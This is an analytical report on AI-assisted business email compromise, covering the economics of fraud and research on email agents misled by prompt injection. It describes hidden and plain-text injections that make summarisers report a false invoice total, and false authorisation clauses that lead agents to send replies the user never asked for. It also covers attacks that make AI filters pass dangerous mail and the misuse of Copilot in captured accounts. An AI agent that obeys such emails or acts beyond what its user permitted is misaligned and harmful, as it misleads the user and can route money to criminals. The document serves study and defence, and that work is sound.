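No study described here measures payment fraud, whether the email comes from a real mailbox or an outside address. In the wider literature, Chen and colleagues found that researchers mainly assess whether AI output resembles plausible phishing, and that fewer measure whether people click, disclose information or pay. They warn against treating fluent or convincing text as evidence that phishing works.

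*Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes an experiment in which a company sent simulated phishing emails to 14,733 employees over 15 months. The company had also planned to simulate CEO fraud, but cancelled that email after it caused internal confusion. A fake order from the chief executive can do more harm than a fake link to a training page, because it can lead staff to start work on a real transfer or doubt the next genuine order.

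The closest measure of how often people do what an AI system asks comes from research on romance scams. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025), 22 participants exchanged messages for a week with two partners. They believed both were human, but one was an AI system. When the partners asked for something, 46% of participants (about ten people) complied with the AI's request and 18% (about four) with the human operator's. Participants also reported trusting the AI more.

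Twenty-two people are too few to give a reliable rate, and a week of friendly conversation is very different from a request to pay an invoice. Still, the study tests an exchange of messages, which the email experiments don't. That matters for BEC because most of the first messages Microsoft counted in spring 2026 only tried to start a conversation, and counting clicks on a single email can't show how such a conversation would end.

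To get closer to an answer without risking money, a company could set up a dummy supplier in its accounts system, announce a change of bank details, and count how many clerks update the record without calling to check.

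## What a fraud attempt costs and earns

Most companies that receive a fraudulent invoice don't pay it, so the few that do have to cover the cost of trying all the others. The expected profit from a campaign of business email compromise is roughly:

**profit = N × (b × p × S × k − c)**

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of attempts, each on a different company | 1,000 |
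| b | Chance that the recipient believes the message | 5% |
| p | Chance that a recipient who believes it goes on to pay | 4% |
| S | Sum taken from a company that pays | $38,400 |
| k | Share of that sum the criminal keeps after cash-out | 40% |
| c | Average cost of an attempt, including the failures | $20 |

In the example, two companies in 1,000 pay a bill as large as the one at Alder & Finch. The criminal keeps $30,720 after spending $20,000, for a profit of $10,720.

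Income is the product of four terms, so halving any one of them halves the income. Here that would turn the profit into a loss of $4,640. Cutting the cost could raise the profit to at most $30,720, even if every attempt were free. To earn more than that, the criminal would have to make more attempts or get more from each one. The terms also affect one another. A larger sum may need a second approver, which lowers p, and a larger campaign is easier for email filters to spot, which lowers b.

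Click rates from phishing experiments are a rough stand-in for b, while p remains unmeasured.

### Half an hour of work or four cents of computing

To measure how much labour AI saves, Heiding and colleagues did by hand what their AI system had done automatically. For four targets, they spent an average of 23 minutes gathering information and 10 minutes writing the email, or about 34 minutes in total when the seconds are included. The AI system did the same job for about four cents in computing charges.

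The paper then models what phishing earns. The expected income from one target is the payoff from a successful fraud multiplied by the chance of a click and the chance that a click leads to money. The cost is the criminal's time, valued at an hourly wage, plus a small fixed cost per email. (The paper prints a minus sign before the fixed cost but adds that cost in its results.) The wage represents what the criminal could earn in an ordinary job, so a profit of zero means that phishing pays the same as that job.

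The payoff of $136 is an industry estimate. The click rates, about 54% for both human experts and AI, come from a 101-person experiment by Heiding and colleagues. The model allows 30 minutes of human time for an expert's email and one minute for an AI email. It also adds a cent per email for new sending domains, which brings the fixed cost of an AI email to five cents. The researchers found no credible figure for how often a click leads to money, so they used conversion rates from legitimate online marketing. The median was 2.35%, with a low of 0.6% in real estate and a high of 7.9% in food and drink.

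The table gives the resulting profit per hour, after subtracting either the average Russian wage of $5.47 or the average American wage of $34.55.

| Conversion rate | Expert, Russian wage | AI, Russian wage | Expert, US wage | AI, US wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | −$4.60 | $17.90 | −$33.70 | −$11.20 |
| 2.35% | −$2.00 | $94.80 | −$31.10 | $65.70 |
| 7.9% | $6.10 | $338.60 | −$22.90 | $309.60 |

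Generic spam lost money in every case. AI emails that a person checked earned less per hour than fully automated ones, because checking took time and barely raised the click rate.

At the middle conversion rate, an email brings in about $1.73 whether an expert or an AI system writes it. Nearly all of the difference in hourly profit comes from the assumptions that an expert spends 30 minutes on each email and a person running the AI spends one minute. The one-minute figure is fairly arbitrary, since the paper also describes full automation as removing all manual work. At six seconds per email, the hourly profit from AI would be about ten times higher.

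The model's assumption that an expert spends half an hour per recipient is harder to defend, because the experts wrote only one email for their whole group. Spread over the 25 or so recipients, half an hour comes to 72 seconds each. In the model, an expert paid Russian wages would then make about $81 an hour at the middle conversion rate, not far below the AI's $95. Heiding and colleagues reply that one email would not suit a larger and more varied audience. That is probably right, but the model still pairs the experts' results from a shared email with the cost of writing to each person separately.

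Building the AI system is a further cost, which Heiding and colleagues put at $16,120 for 260 hours of an engineer's time. If the criminal's time is valued at Russian wages, each target contributes about $0.30 toward that cost at the low conversion rate, $1.58 at the middle rate and $5.64 at the high rate. The criminal would have to target 54,123, 10,213 or 2,859 people, respectively, to recover it. These thresholds are likely too high now, because AI can do much of the programming. They also assume American pay for the engineer and Russian pay for the criminal.

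The payoff is a bigger problem when applying the model to BEC. The mean reported BEC loss is about $123,000, roughly 900 times the $136 in the model. If the payoff were $123,000 and nothing else changed, a human expert would make over $3,000 an hour, which is implausibly high for work that anyone who can write a good email could do. So the chance that a believable email leads to a BEC payment must be far below 2.35%, or the work after the first email must cost a great deal.

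Heiding and colleagues' model leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money, so they say its profit estimates are probably too high. The click rate they used may also inflate the estimates. At the 10% rate that personalised AI emails achieved at TU Braunschweig, the AI's profit at Russian wages falls to about $11 an hour with the middle conversion rate and becomes a loss with the low one.

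The saving in labour is more believable than the profits, and it matters most for small thefts. At the average American wage, 34 minutes of work costs about $20. If one attempt in 500 succeeds, as in the invented example, a criminal working by hand has to keep $10,000 from each success to break even. With AI, at five cents an attempt, $25 is enough. Half an hour of work was always trivial compared with the chance of a very large payment, so AI probably does more to make small companies worth attacking than large ones.

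### Replies that cost more than they bring in

Some of the work that model leaves out is spent on people who answer but never pay. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Cormac Herley of Microsoft treats them as the main expense of a fraud in which a stranger promises a fortune and then asks for money. The first email costs almost nothing to send, but each reply starts a long correspondence, and many people who reply see through the story before they send anything.

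Suppose that a share d of people would pay if the criminal pursued them. Each of them brings a net gain of G, and each of the others wastes a cost of C. Herley shows that pursuing everyone is profitable only if:

**d > C / (G + C)**

If 1% of people would pay, the gain from each has to be more than 99 times the cost of a failure.

When fewer people would pay, the criminal has to be selective, and selection is imperfect. In one of Herley's examples, the gain is nine times the cost, and the criminal can tell a good prospect from a bad one 90% of the time. If one person in ten would pay, the criminal profits most by pursuing 82% of the potential payers. If only one in a hundred would, the most profitable share drops to 34%, because pursuing the rest would waste too much effort on people who won't pay. So when potential payers become ten times rarer, the number of victims falls by a factor of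 almost 24.

A criminal can run out of money before a profitable strategy pays off. If one attack in 1,000 succeeds, there is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 will all fail. At $20 per attack, the criminal would have spent $20,000 and earned nothing.

Herley's answer to the question in his title is that an absurd story spares the criminal the work of selecting victims. Sceptical people don't reply, so the criminal spends time only on the most gullible. In an online collection of such emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria, although the country's name had become a byword for this kind of fraud. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley counted the emails scammers sent and had no data on which ones worked. Beginners may simply be copying an old format because it takes little effort, while a few scammers with better stories make most of the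 money. This is a fair objection to his explanation of the Nigerian story, but useless replies take up scammers' time whether or not that explanation is right.

An absurd story would not work on an accounts department, but BEC criminals can select people by their job instead. Their usual vague first message seems to cost less than the conversation that follows. If AI can hold that conversation, C falls and selection matters less. A criminal who keeps $15,360 from each payment, as in the invented example, and spends $20 on each person who replies needs at least one in 768 of them to pay. At 50 cents each, one in about 30,700 would be enough.

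### Why most possible attacks never happen

Many attacks would work on somebody but never become common. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Herley, attributes this to the difference between what an attack earns from one victim and what it earns on average. A criminal who tries a method on a large population pays for every attempt but earns only from those that succeed, and usually can't tell beforehand which those will be.

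Their example is a bank customer whose password is the name of a dog. Suppose 1% of customers choose such a password, and a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of customers and the bank username for 1%. The method then opens about one account in a million. If 100 criminals try it, they all get into the same few accounts and have to share the money. The careless customer escapes because too few others are careless in the same way to make the attack profitable. The bank may also catch the transfer after everything else has worked, which lowers the return on every method of attack.

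Herley's later essay *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* distinguishes scalable attacks, where reaching twice as many people costs only slightly more, from non-scalable attacks, where it costs twice as much. Herley counts spear phishing as non-scalable because someone has to research each target. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, criminals who spend effort on each target need people worth much more than average, whom they can find only if that value is visible and concentrated in a few people.

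Companies fit this description better than private individuals. Their size and the identities of their finance staff are often public, and a single payment may be worth thousands of times the labour needed to get it. This probably explains why BEC was already lucrative when criminals wrote every email themselves. The theory was mainly about ordinary internet users, and it explains the safety of a small furniture maker better than that of Google.

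AI weakens the protection that small companies had because they took too much work to target. At four cents each, researching and writing to 100,000 people with AI would cost $4,000. A person spending 34 minutes on each would need about 28 years of full-time work.

AI can do most of the research, writing and translation, and can sort and answer many of the replies. Criminals still need addresses to send from, filters still block some of their messages, and second approvers and suspicious banks still stop some payments. Criminals also compete with one another. If all of them can send good emails cheaply, the same clerk will receive more of these emails and may become harder to fool. Heiding and colleagues warn that the large profits in their model may last only until people and companies adapt.

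Early evidence from programming for cybercrime also suggests that cheaper labour may not change much. net.wars' *The Sutton effect* reports that Ben Collier, Jack Hughes and Daniel Thomas found that AI programming tools had changed cybercrime little so far. Criminals had already automated much of the simpler work. The study concerned code, though, and AI may save more time on researching and writing a personal email.

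### Searching each victim's data

Cheap labour can raise a criminal's income as well as lower costs. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing the attack. Criminals have had to choose between depth (a lot of work on one valuable target) and breadth (the same crude method for everyone). Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is a typical broad attack. Criminals hold files for ransom because nearly everyone wants their files back, even if a particular victim would pay more to protect something else.

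A language model can read each victim's data closely and look for that something else, even when an attack has many victims. Carlini and colleagues tested this on about half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They first searched for passwords. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300, and nearly a third of the items it flagged were false alarms. A language model found over 600, with fewer than 5% false alarms. The conventional search cost $1.50, and the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100.

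They then gave a more capable model all of each employee's correspondence together. Without human help, it worked out from remarks scattered across many emails that one employee had a personal secret a criminal could use for blackmail. No single message had to state the secret, so a keyword search could easily have missed it.

Only one of the models they tried, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could do this reliably, and running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars. Carlini and colleagues therefore consider some of these attacks too expensive to use widely. But they expect prices to fall, noting that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 at less than a hundredth of the price. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from the number of passwords found, because people emailed passwords far more often in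 Enron's day.

At several thousand dollars for 150 people, the experiment cost perhaps $20 to $50 per person. That is too much to spend on a random home computer, which may contain nothing worth selling. For the mailbox of someone who handles company payments, it is small compared with the average BEC loss, so the caveat about cost matters less for BEC than for attacks on consumers. However, the experiment didn't test payment fraud, and finding a secret that could be used for blackmail is a different task from finding an unpaid invoice.

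Carlini and colleagues also argue that a model's mistakes matter little to a criminal, because if 10% of attempts fail, the attack loses only 10% of its value. This seems right for a search the victim never notices, but less convincing for an email to a clerk. A wrong detail can prompt the clerk to warn colleagues or call the supplier, and the criminal may then also lose access to the mailbox.

### Getting the money out

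A criminal can still lose a payment after it reaches the chosen account, because banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. The thief therefore sends the victim's money to a money mule, who passes it on by a method that nobody can reverse. *Phishing and Money Mules*, also by Florêncio and Herley, concludes that recruiting these mules appears to be the bottleneck in online bank fraud, and that stealing passwords is easier. When the bank cancels the first transfer, the mule is left owing the money. US rules guarantee that consumers get their money back after a password theft, so the mule bears the loss, as Florêncio and Herley (2011) explain in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*

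A criminal can also use each mule no more than once or twice before the transactions start to bounce, Herley writes in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*. The essay mentions reports that stolen bank credentials sell for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account, which makes sense if credentials are plentiful and ways of emptying accounts are scarce. SecurityWeek describes criminals flying accomplices to the United States and across Europe to act as mules. Some bought the tickets with stolen credit cards, but the effort still suggests that mules are hard to find.

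This evidence is indirect, and most of it is over a decade old. It also concerns stolen passwords, whereas in BEC the company's own staff authorise the payment, which gives the bank less reason to suspect or reverse it. A single account can also receive a very large sum, and the criminals who defrauded Arup needed only five accounts for HK$200 million.

Cash-out therefore probably limits the number of BEC payments more than their size. In the invented example, 1,000 attempts produce two payments, which one or two mules can handle. If AI allowed 100,000 attempts with the same chance of success, there would be 200 payments, and the criminal would need at least 100 mules. With only ten, the criminal could collect at most 20 of those payments. Once there are more payments than the criminal can cash out, a rise in N, b or p adds no income, but a rise in S still does.

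Reusing an account is risky for criminals, as the linked thefts in Missouri and Oregon showed. Criminals took that risk with a payment of over $6 million, which suggests that good accounts were still scarce in 2025, though they may just have been careless.

The FBI's recovery team froze 58% of the money at stake in the cases it took on, which left criminals at most 42%, but it took on only a small share of cases. So for BEC, k is probably somewhere between 0.4 and nearly 1 before mules and money launderers take their cut. Nobody seems to have published a recent figure for that cut.

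AI might loosen this limit too, since recruiting mules partly involves persuading strangers by message. The recruit would still need a bank account that can receive the money, and the bank may notice when a large payment arrives and leaves the same day.

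## Agents misled by the email they read

When an email agent reads a fraudulent invoice before the clerk does, the criminal has to get it past both the agent and the clerk. The agent may follow an instruction planted in the email or treat a false statement in it as true. The usual defences against prompt injection address only planted instructions.

### Obeying an email and believing it

Suppose the purchasing manager at Alder & Finch asks an agent to list the bills due this week. If the agent lists the altered bill from Korpela Timber, payable to the new account, it has done what the manager asked but has also passed on a false account number.

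In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give the example of an email requesting a travel refund and stating that the head of department has approved it. Whether the refund is appropriate depends on whether the head of department really approved it, which an agent can't tell from the email. An agent that ignored all such statements would never be fooled by a false one, but it would also delay refunds that had been approved.

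Security writers don't agree on names for these failures. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian count both obedience and false belief as prompt injection, whereas here the term covers only obedience. *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, by the email protection vendor Sublime Security, calls an injection "direct" if it tries to make an agent act and "indirect" if it tries to make a security filter pass a dangerous email as safe. A company shopping for a product that stops prompt injection may therefore need to ask whether the product also protects against false statements.

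### Why models confuse content with commands

Ordinary software can enforce a separation between commands and data. As the data security company Cohesity explains, the computer's hardware stops a user's program from writing to the operating system's protected memory. A language model has no such barrier. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any emails the agent has opened as a single stream of tokens (words and pieces of words).

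Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, describe an agent's choice at each step as a function of all this material together. In simplified form:

**next action = π(P, U, M, T)**

P is the developer's standing instructions, U is the user's request, M is the mail available to the model at that step, T is the set of tools it can use, and π is the model's way of choosing what to do. A stranger who knows only the user's address can write part of M and nothing else. But the model can't ignore M, because it needs M to determine when the sawmill's bill is due.

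Developers mark the source of each part of the model's input and train models to give the developer and the user priority over outside content. Cohesity credits this training with meaningful progress. It makes a model strongly inclined to ignore strangers' instructions, but the model can still follow them. The training works best against crude attempts. If the user has asked for a summary and an email tells the agent to send out private messages, that instruction conflicts with the user's request, the developer's instructions and the model's training against harmful acts, so the agent usually ignores it.

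Email makes it harder to separate instructions from data, because colleagues use it to ask one another to forward, confirm and pay things. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that any interaction with a third party involves some kind of instruction. Ignoring every request in an email would protect an agent from injection, but the agent would then be of little use to a purchasing manager.

### A false total in plain view

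Two laboratory tests by the security company Forcepoint show that the problem extends beyond hidden commands. In August 2026 its researcher Ben Gibney built a bare email summariser around Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and gave it two emails that looked almost identical on screen, one of which contained an instruction the reader couldn't see. *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* reports that all ten summaries of the altered email gave a false date and a false invoice total of €46,200, more than five times the real figure. None of the ten summaries of the clean email did. None of the false summaries warned the reader that the email contained conflicting information.

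The added text was both hidden and an instruction, so this test could not show whether either feature alone would have been enough. Forcepoint separated them in a second test, published on September 28. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how the researchers put forged content into an email thread and presented it in three ways, one of them in plain view. They wrote two versions of each, one with an explicit instruction to the AI and one without, and ran each of the six emails through a summariser ten times.

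*AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能* (三村, 2026) reports that a false invoice total of €46,200 (the true total was €8,650) and a false date appeared in all 60 AI summaries, including the ten made from an email with no hidden text and no instruction to the AI. In the three versions of the email that did contain an instruction, it caused the summaries to omit all four true facts that the researchers had chosen beforehand, so a reader would have had little reason to doubt the false total.

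The 60 out of 60 result is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers set the model's randomness to zero, so ten runs on one email are close to a single run repeated, and all six emails contained the same lie and were read in the same mail program. The researchers also deliberately left out every safeguard. The test therefore can't predict how often a commercial assistant would make this mistake. It does establish that an AI system can pass on a forged figure from an email with no hidden content or instructions, because one clear case is enough to show that this is possible.

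Gibney recommends giving the model only the text that the recipient can see, which would have worked against the August email. It would not have helped with the September email, because the recipient could see everything in it. Software that looks for wording typical of commands would have missed that email too, as Forcepoint itself concludes. Such filters examine only the text, and the text of an invoice doesn't show whether €46,200 is the right amount. The mail server's record of incoming messages could have exposed this forgery, because the forged message had never arrived. It could not have exposed the bill from Korpela Timber, which did come from the sawmill's mailbox.

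A person skimming the thread might have made the same mistake, and criminals already count on that. The million invoice emails that Microsoft detected in August 2026 included an invented forwarded conversation between the impersonated chief executive and the supposed software supplier. The criminal wrote it for accounts staff, but it could also have misled an agent summarising the email, even if the criminal had never considered such agents.

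### What has turned up in real mail

The best-known early case was EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security found before any known criminal did. A single email could have led Copilot to pass company data to an outsider without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers by the time Aim published the details in June 2025, and it said that no customer had been affected.

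Criminals were trying related methods at about that time. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (July 2025) reports that the security company's analysts had found harmful prompts inside innocent-looking emails. A year later, most injections still seem to have been aimed at something other than email agents. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, June 2026) reports that almost all the prompt injection Sublime was seeing was meant to make AI security tools pass dangerous emails as safe. Such attacks target the filter in front of the mailbox, so they don't require the recipient to have an agent.

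It isn't clear that those attempts achieve much. A Sublime engineer told IT Brew they had seen a few dozen distinct cases in a single week. They had not seen the tactic work, but could picture a situation where it would.

In October 2026 two companies described emails that addressed the recipient's assistant. On October 22 Sublime observed an invoice fraud that contained a hidden instruction for email agents, and it published its findings on October 26. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that the criminals sent bills for about $88,000 in the name of a North American cybersecurity company. They posed as founders or chief executives of the companies they were billing, wrote mostly to financial controllers, and added invented earlier replies. The hidden instruction was to perform a routine clerical step, which might have moved the invoice closer to payment without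 the agent handling any money.

Sublime tested the email on several AI models. Some did not mention the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some identified the injection and advised the user to report the message. Trent does not name the models, give rates or report that any of them carried out the instruction, so the results suggest only that a company's exposure depends partly on which model it uses. A model that does not mention the hidden text is not clearly safe. Even if it ignored the instruction, the user does not learn that the invoice contained one, which would be a strong reason not to pay.

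Barracuda described a phishing campaign on October 7. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the message looked like ordinary internal correspondence and contained a conventional phishing lure for the recipient and hidden text for the recipient's AI assistant. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant might describe it as legitimate or urgent in a summary and so lead the recipient back to the lure. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

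Barracuda also gave an example much closer to BEC, in which an invoice email contained instructions for a summarising AI to list a change in the supplier's payment details as a priority task. At Alder & Finch, a note from the supplier announced the new bank account. In Barracuda's example, the announcement would reach the clerk through the company's own software, and the clerk may be less wary of a to-do list than of a supplier's email.

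These reports are good evidence that criminals are trying to reach email agents, but poor evidence that the attempts succeed. Hidden text takes almost no effort to add to an email that the criminal is sending anyway, so criminals might keep including it even if it hardly ever worked. Sublime and Barracuda also sell protection against such emails, and neither seems to have published a count of those aimed at agents.

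There appear to be no publicly confirmed cases of money lost through a misled email agent. *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (May 2026), from the security company Darktrace, puts the number of confirmed prompt injection victims at only a handful. The closest reports of financial loss involve web pages. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) summarises research by the security company Zscaler on two campaigns in which malicious websites led AI agents to make unauthorised payments that cost their users money. An AI system wrote that summary, so it deserves some caution. The lack of confirmed email cases is only weak reassurance, since victims may not know that an agent was involved.

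### How often agents fail in tests

Researchers can attack a test agent hundreds of times without harming anyone, so they know far more about how often agents fall for malicious emails than about how often clerks pay scammers. They usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

Wu and colleagues tested agents built on four software frameworks. The attacker could email the user but had no access to the account, the mail server or the agent. The agents relied on the developer's standing instructions and the underlying models' safety training. General-purpose attacks from earlier research succeeded in 4.58% to 8.13% of attempts. Wu and colleagues' own attack, designed for email agents, succeeded in 353 of 480 trials (73.54%).

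The researchers then tested 63 real applications in 870 combinations with different models and email services. The new attack took control of every application, needing an average of 1.84 to 1.89 attempts for the first success. If each attempt had the same chance of success, a little over 50% of emails would work. This rate is lower than in the controlled trials, but a criminal who sent two or three emails would still usually succeed.

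The harms in the study were collecting private information, sending phishing emails, giving the user deceptive answers and disrupting the mail service. Payment fraud was not one of them. The phishing emails come closest to BEC, because the user's colleagues would receive them from a genuine address.

Most general-purpose defences did little against the new attack. Defences that check whether an action fits the user's task lowered its success rate but did not check its false premise. A prototype that verified the situation with the mail system before the agent acted could effectively block the attack, but none of the existing applications did this. Wu and colleagues reported their findings to 67 vendors, 22 of which formally acknowledged the risk. The flaws now have 16 entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

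Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found an even wider gap between old attacks and new ones. Fixed attacks on their email assistant succeeded less than 1% of the time, while a process that kept revising its attacks succeeded 96.7% of the time. The models tested across their experiments included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were leading models in early 2026. Newer models may well be more resistant, but a low success rate for familiar attacks would be poor evidence of that, since these agents also resisted familiar attacks.

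The 73.54% and 96.7% figures come from attacks that researchers built to expose weaknesses, and the researchers could see whether an attempt had worked. The figures are therefore not estimates of what happens when an average fraudulent email reaches an average agent. A criminal who sends one hidden instruction to thousands of companies probably gets results closer to the low rates, and seldom finds out why an attempt failed.

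#### False permission

None of those rates separates obeying an email from believing it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested belief separately with 4,200 pairs of emails. The emails in each pair differed only in one clause, which in one version claimed an authorisation the user had never given and in the other was neutral. Neither version used wording typical of an injection.

The agent could send email. In half of the tests the user asked it only to summarise, so it was not supposed to send anything. In the other half the user asked it to reply. The researchers compared Llama 3.3 70B, an open model Meta released in 2024, with SecAlign, a version of it trained to resist prompt injection.

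| Model | Clause in the email | Replied when the user wanted only a summary | Replied when the user wanted a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | Neutral | 49.8% | 97.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | False authorisation | 54.0% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign | Neutral | 85.1% | 99.7% |
| SecAlign | False authorisation | 88.2% | 99.8% |

The false claim of authorisation raised the reply rate by only three or four percentage points. The main problem was that both models often replied without it, when the user had asked only for a summary. They had a partial excuse, because some of the neutral emails said an automatic reply would be acceptable, and the developer's instructions allowed the agent to act when appropriate. The replies were also harmless confirmations, and a model might be more careful with a payment.

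SecAlign, the model with extra protection, did much worse than the model without that protection. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training may have taught it to react to certain patterns of wording, or may have assumed a simpler situation in which outside content never justifies an action. The result shows that a model can become better at resisting injected commands and worse at keeping to what its user asked for, but a comparison of two related models from an earlier generation can't establish that such training usually backfires.

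The extra training also made SecAlign less likely than Llama to warn users about attacks. The researchers gave both models about 4,300 injections that people had written for a public competition, and asked the models to summarise the emails and flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent any emails in response, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign flagged 54.6%.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested two of Meta's filters, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on the paired emails. They measured how often each filter would rate a randomly chosen email with a false authorisation as more suspicious than a randomly chosen neutral one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the filters scored 0.43 and 0.59. They probably couldn't have done much better, because whether the authorisation was false depended only on what the user had permitted, and the filters were given the email without the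 user's request.

They also found that when one message contained several requests, agents treated permission for one as permission for another in up to 65% of cases. The altered bill from Korpela Timber contains two requests to Alder & Finch, one to pay for some oak and one to replace the sawmill's bank details. A manager who tells an agent to process the bill has agreed to the payment but may not know about the new account. The experiment did not involve bank details, so the 65% figure can't be applied to them, but the mistake that costs Alder & Finch its money is of the same type.

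Agents were also more likely to accept requests beyond their remit when they had little history with their user. Users tend to delegate in casual, ambiguous language, and an agent with no record of earlier decisions has to guess what the user meant. A company may therefore be most exposed in the weeks after it installs an agent.

### Will agents always be vulnerable?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that better training cannot fully solve the problem. They start from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that whether someone may pass on information depends on who is sending it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what terms. A clerk may give a supplier's account number to the company's bank but not to a caller who happens to ask. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same test to an agent's actions, and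 their argument, which they describe as informal, runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on facts about its context, such as who asked for it and who approved it.
2. For any action that a criminal wants, some set of facts would make it appropriate, and the criminal can assert those facts in an email.
3. At the moment of decision, the agent has no independent way to tell a false assertion from a true one.
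4. Some assertions of the same kind are true, and an agent has to act on them to be useful.

If all four premises hold, no rule can stop every false assertion without also stopping some true ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian add that even an agent that knows who sent a request, and on what authority, must still judge whether acting on it is legitimate. They imagine an email that asks the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting and may leave. Confirming serves the user's interests if the story is true, but an attacker could invent the same story to get the agent to confirm.

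The argument seems sound, but it proves less than the paper's title suggests. It concerns only whether false claims can ever get through, so an agent that accepted one in a million would still confirm it. The argument would also hold for people. The clerk at Alder & Finch couldn't check the claim from the email alone, and it would have justified the change if it had been true. Because Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian count false statements as prompt injection, their argument leaves open the possibility that models will learn to ignore injected commands almost perfectly. Sublime Security is less hopeful about that, and treats injection as a risk companies have to manage because no complete technical solution exists today.

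The best reply is to reject the third premise, because an agent need not decide from the email alone. It can look up the supplier's record, compare earlier invoices or ask a person. It can also wait instead of acting or refusing. Holding a change of bank details until someone has confirmed it stops false changes and delays genuine ones only a little. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept much of this. They restrict their claim to cases where the agent lacks the evidence when it decides, and they call for ways to verify context. The prototype that blocked Wu and colleagues' attack is a small working example.

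Checking takes time, and an agent that asked about every email would save nobody any work. The case for checking is therefore strongest for actions that are rare, risky and easy to recognise, such as changing a supplier's account number. It is weaker for the summaries, replies and forwarded messages that make up most of an agent's work, even though a false summary can lead to a payment.

The evidence must also come from a source the criminal can't write to. The video call at Arup didn't meet that requirement, and earlier emails from the sawmill wouldn't either if the criminal had been in its mailbox long enough to send some of them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect the same problem with agents that remember past dealings. A longer memory gives an agent more to check a claim against, but it also lets a patient criminal supply false history early and rely on it later.

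## Agents used to impersonate their users

In impersonation from within, an attacker writes to someone from a colleague's real account. The attacker can draw on real conversations and so avoid many of the mistakes an outsider might make.

Criminals impersonated email users by hand long before email agents existed. An agent lets them search an account's mail and write as its owner more quickly. It also adds a second set of workspace credentials, which a criminal can steal or trick someone into granting.

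### Four routes to the same mailbox

Suppose a criminal wants the clerk at Alder & Finch to receive a message from the purchasing manager's real account. An agent could be involved in four ways:

- Captured account: the criminal signs in as the manager and uses the manager's assistant.
- Misled agent: the criminal stays outside and sends an email that leads the manager's agent to write to the clerk.
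- Stolen token: the criminal steals the access token that lets the agent open the mailbox, perhaps from the company that supplies the agent.
- False agent: the manager or an administrator approves an agent that the criminal controls.

These routes give the criminal different amounts of control. A criminal who signs in as the manager can open everything the manager can. A stolen token or a false agent has only the permissions somebody approved. If those permissions cover reading mail but not sending it, the criminal can't write from the account but can still collect details for a more convincing imitation from outside the account. A criminal who misleads an agent may only get it to send a single message, without seeing the mailbox.

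In tests by Wu and colleagues, misled agents sent phishing emails from their users' accounts. There seems to be no confirmed case of theft carried out this way.

### Barracuda's demonstration

Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat*, published in August 2026, describes a test of what a criminal could do with the AI assistant in a captured account. The company's Red Team, which attacks systems to test them, started with one employee's account and Microsoft's Copilot. It ended by simulating the diversion of a $247,500 payment, about twice the average BEC loss reported to the FBI. The payment seems to have been invented for the exercise, so its size doesn't indicate what a criminal would usually find.

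The request to change the bank details came from the chief executive's account, which the team had also taken over. It passed every authentication check, because such checks verify where a message came from but not who is using the account. The request also concerned a transfer the finance team was already expecting. As with the altered bill from Korpela Timber, almost everything in it was true except the destination of the money.

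Barracuda concludes that the assistant made the attackers faster and more effective at using the access they already had, but created no new privileges. It acknowledges that the attack is not fundamentally new. In Cyber Daily's *AI assistants can accelerate business email compromise to warp speed* (2026), Barracuda researcher Daniel Avulov describes assistants as potential "unwitting malicious insiders".

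The claim about speed is plausible, but the demonstration didn't measure it. Although Copilot summarised the chief executive's financial emails within seconds, Barracuda doesn't say how long the whole exercise took or compare it with a person searching the same mailbox by hand. Barracuda also sells email security, and its account ends by recommending its own products. This makes its admission that the assistant added no privileges more credible, since a security seller has little to gain from playing down a threat.

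At the Black Hat conference in August 2024, Michael Bargury, a cofounder of Zenity and former Microsoft security architect, presented five ways to misuse Copilot. *Microsoft’s AI Copilot can be weaponized as an ‘automated phishing machine’* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that several required a compromised account. As in Barracuda's test two years later, the assistant could find sensitive information and imitate the account owner's writing style. But Bargury also got Copilot to reveal information that its user had no permission to view. An assistant therefore limits an attacker to the user's own privileges only if its access controls work.

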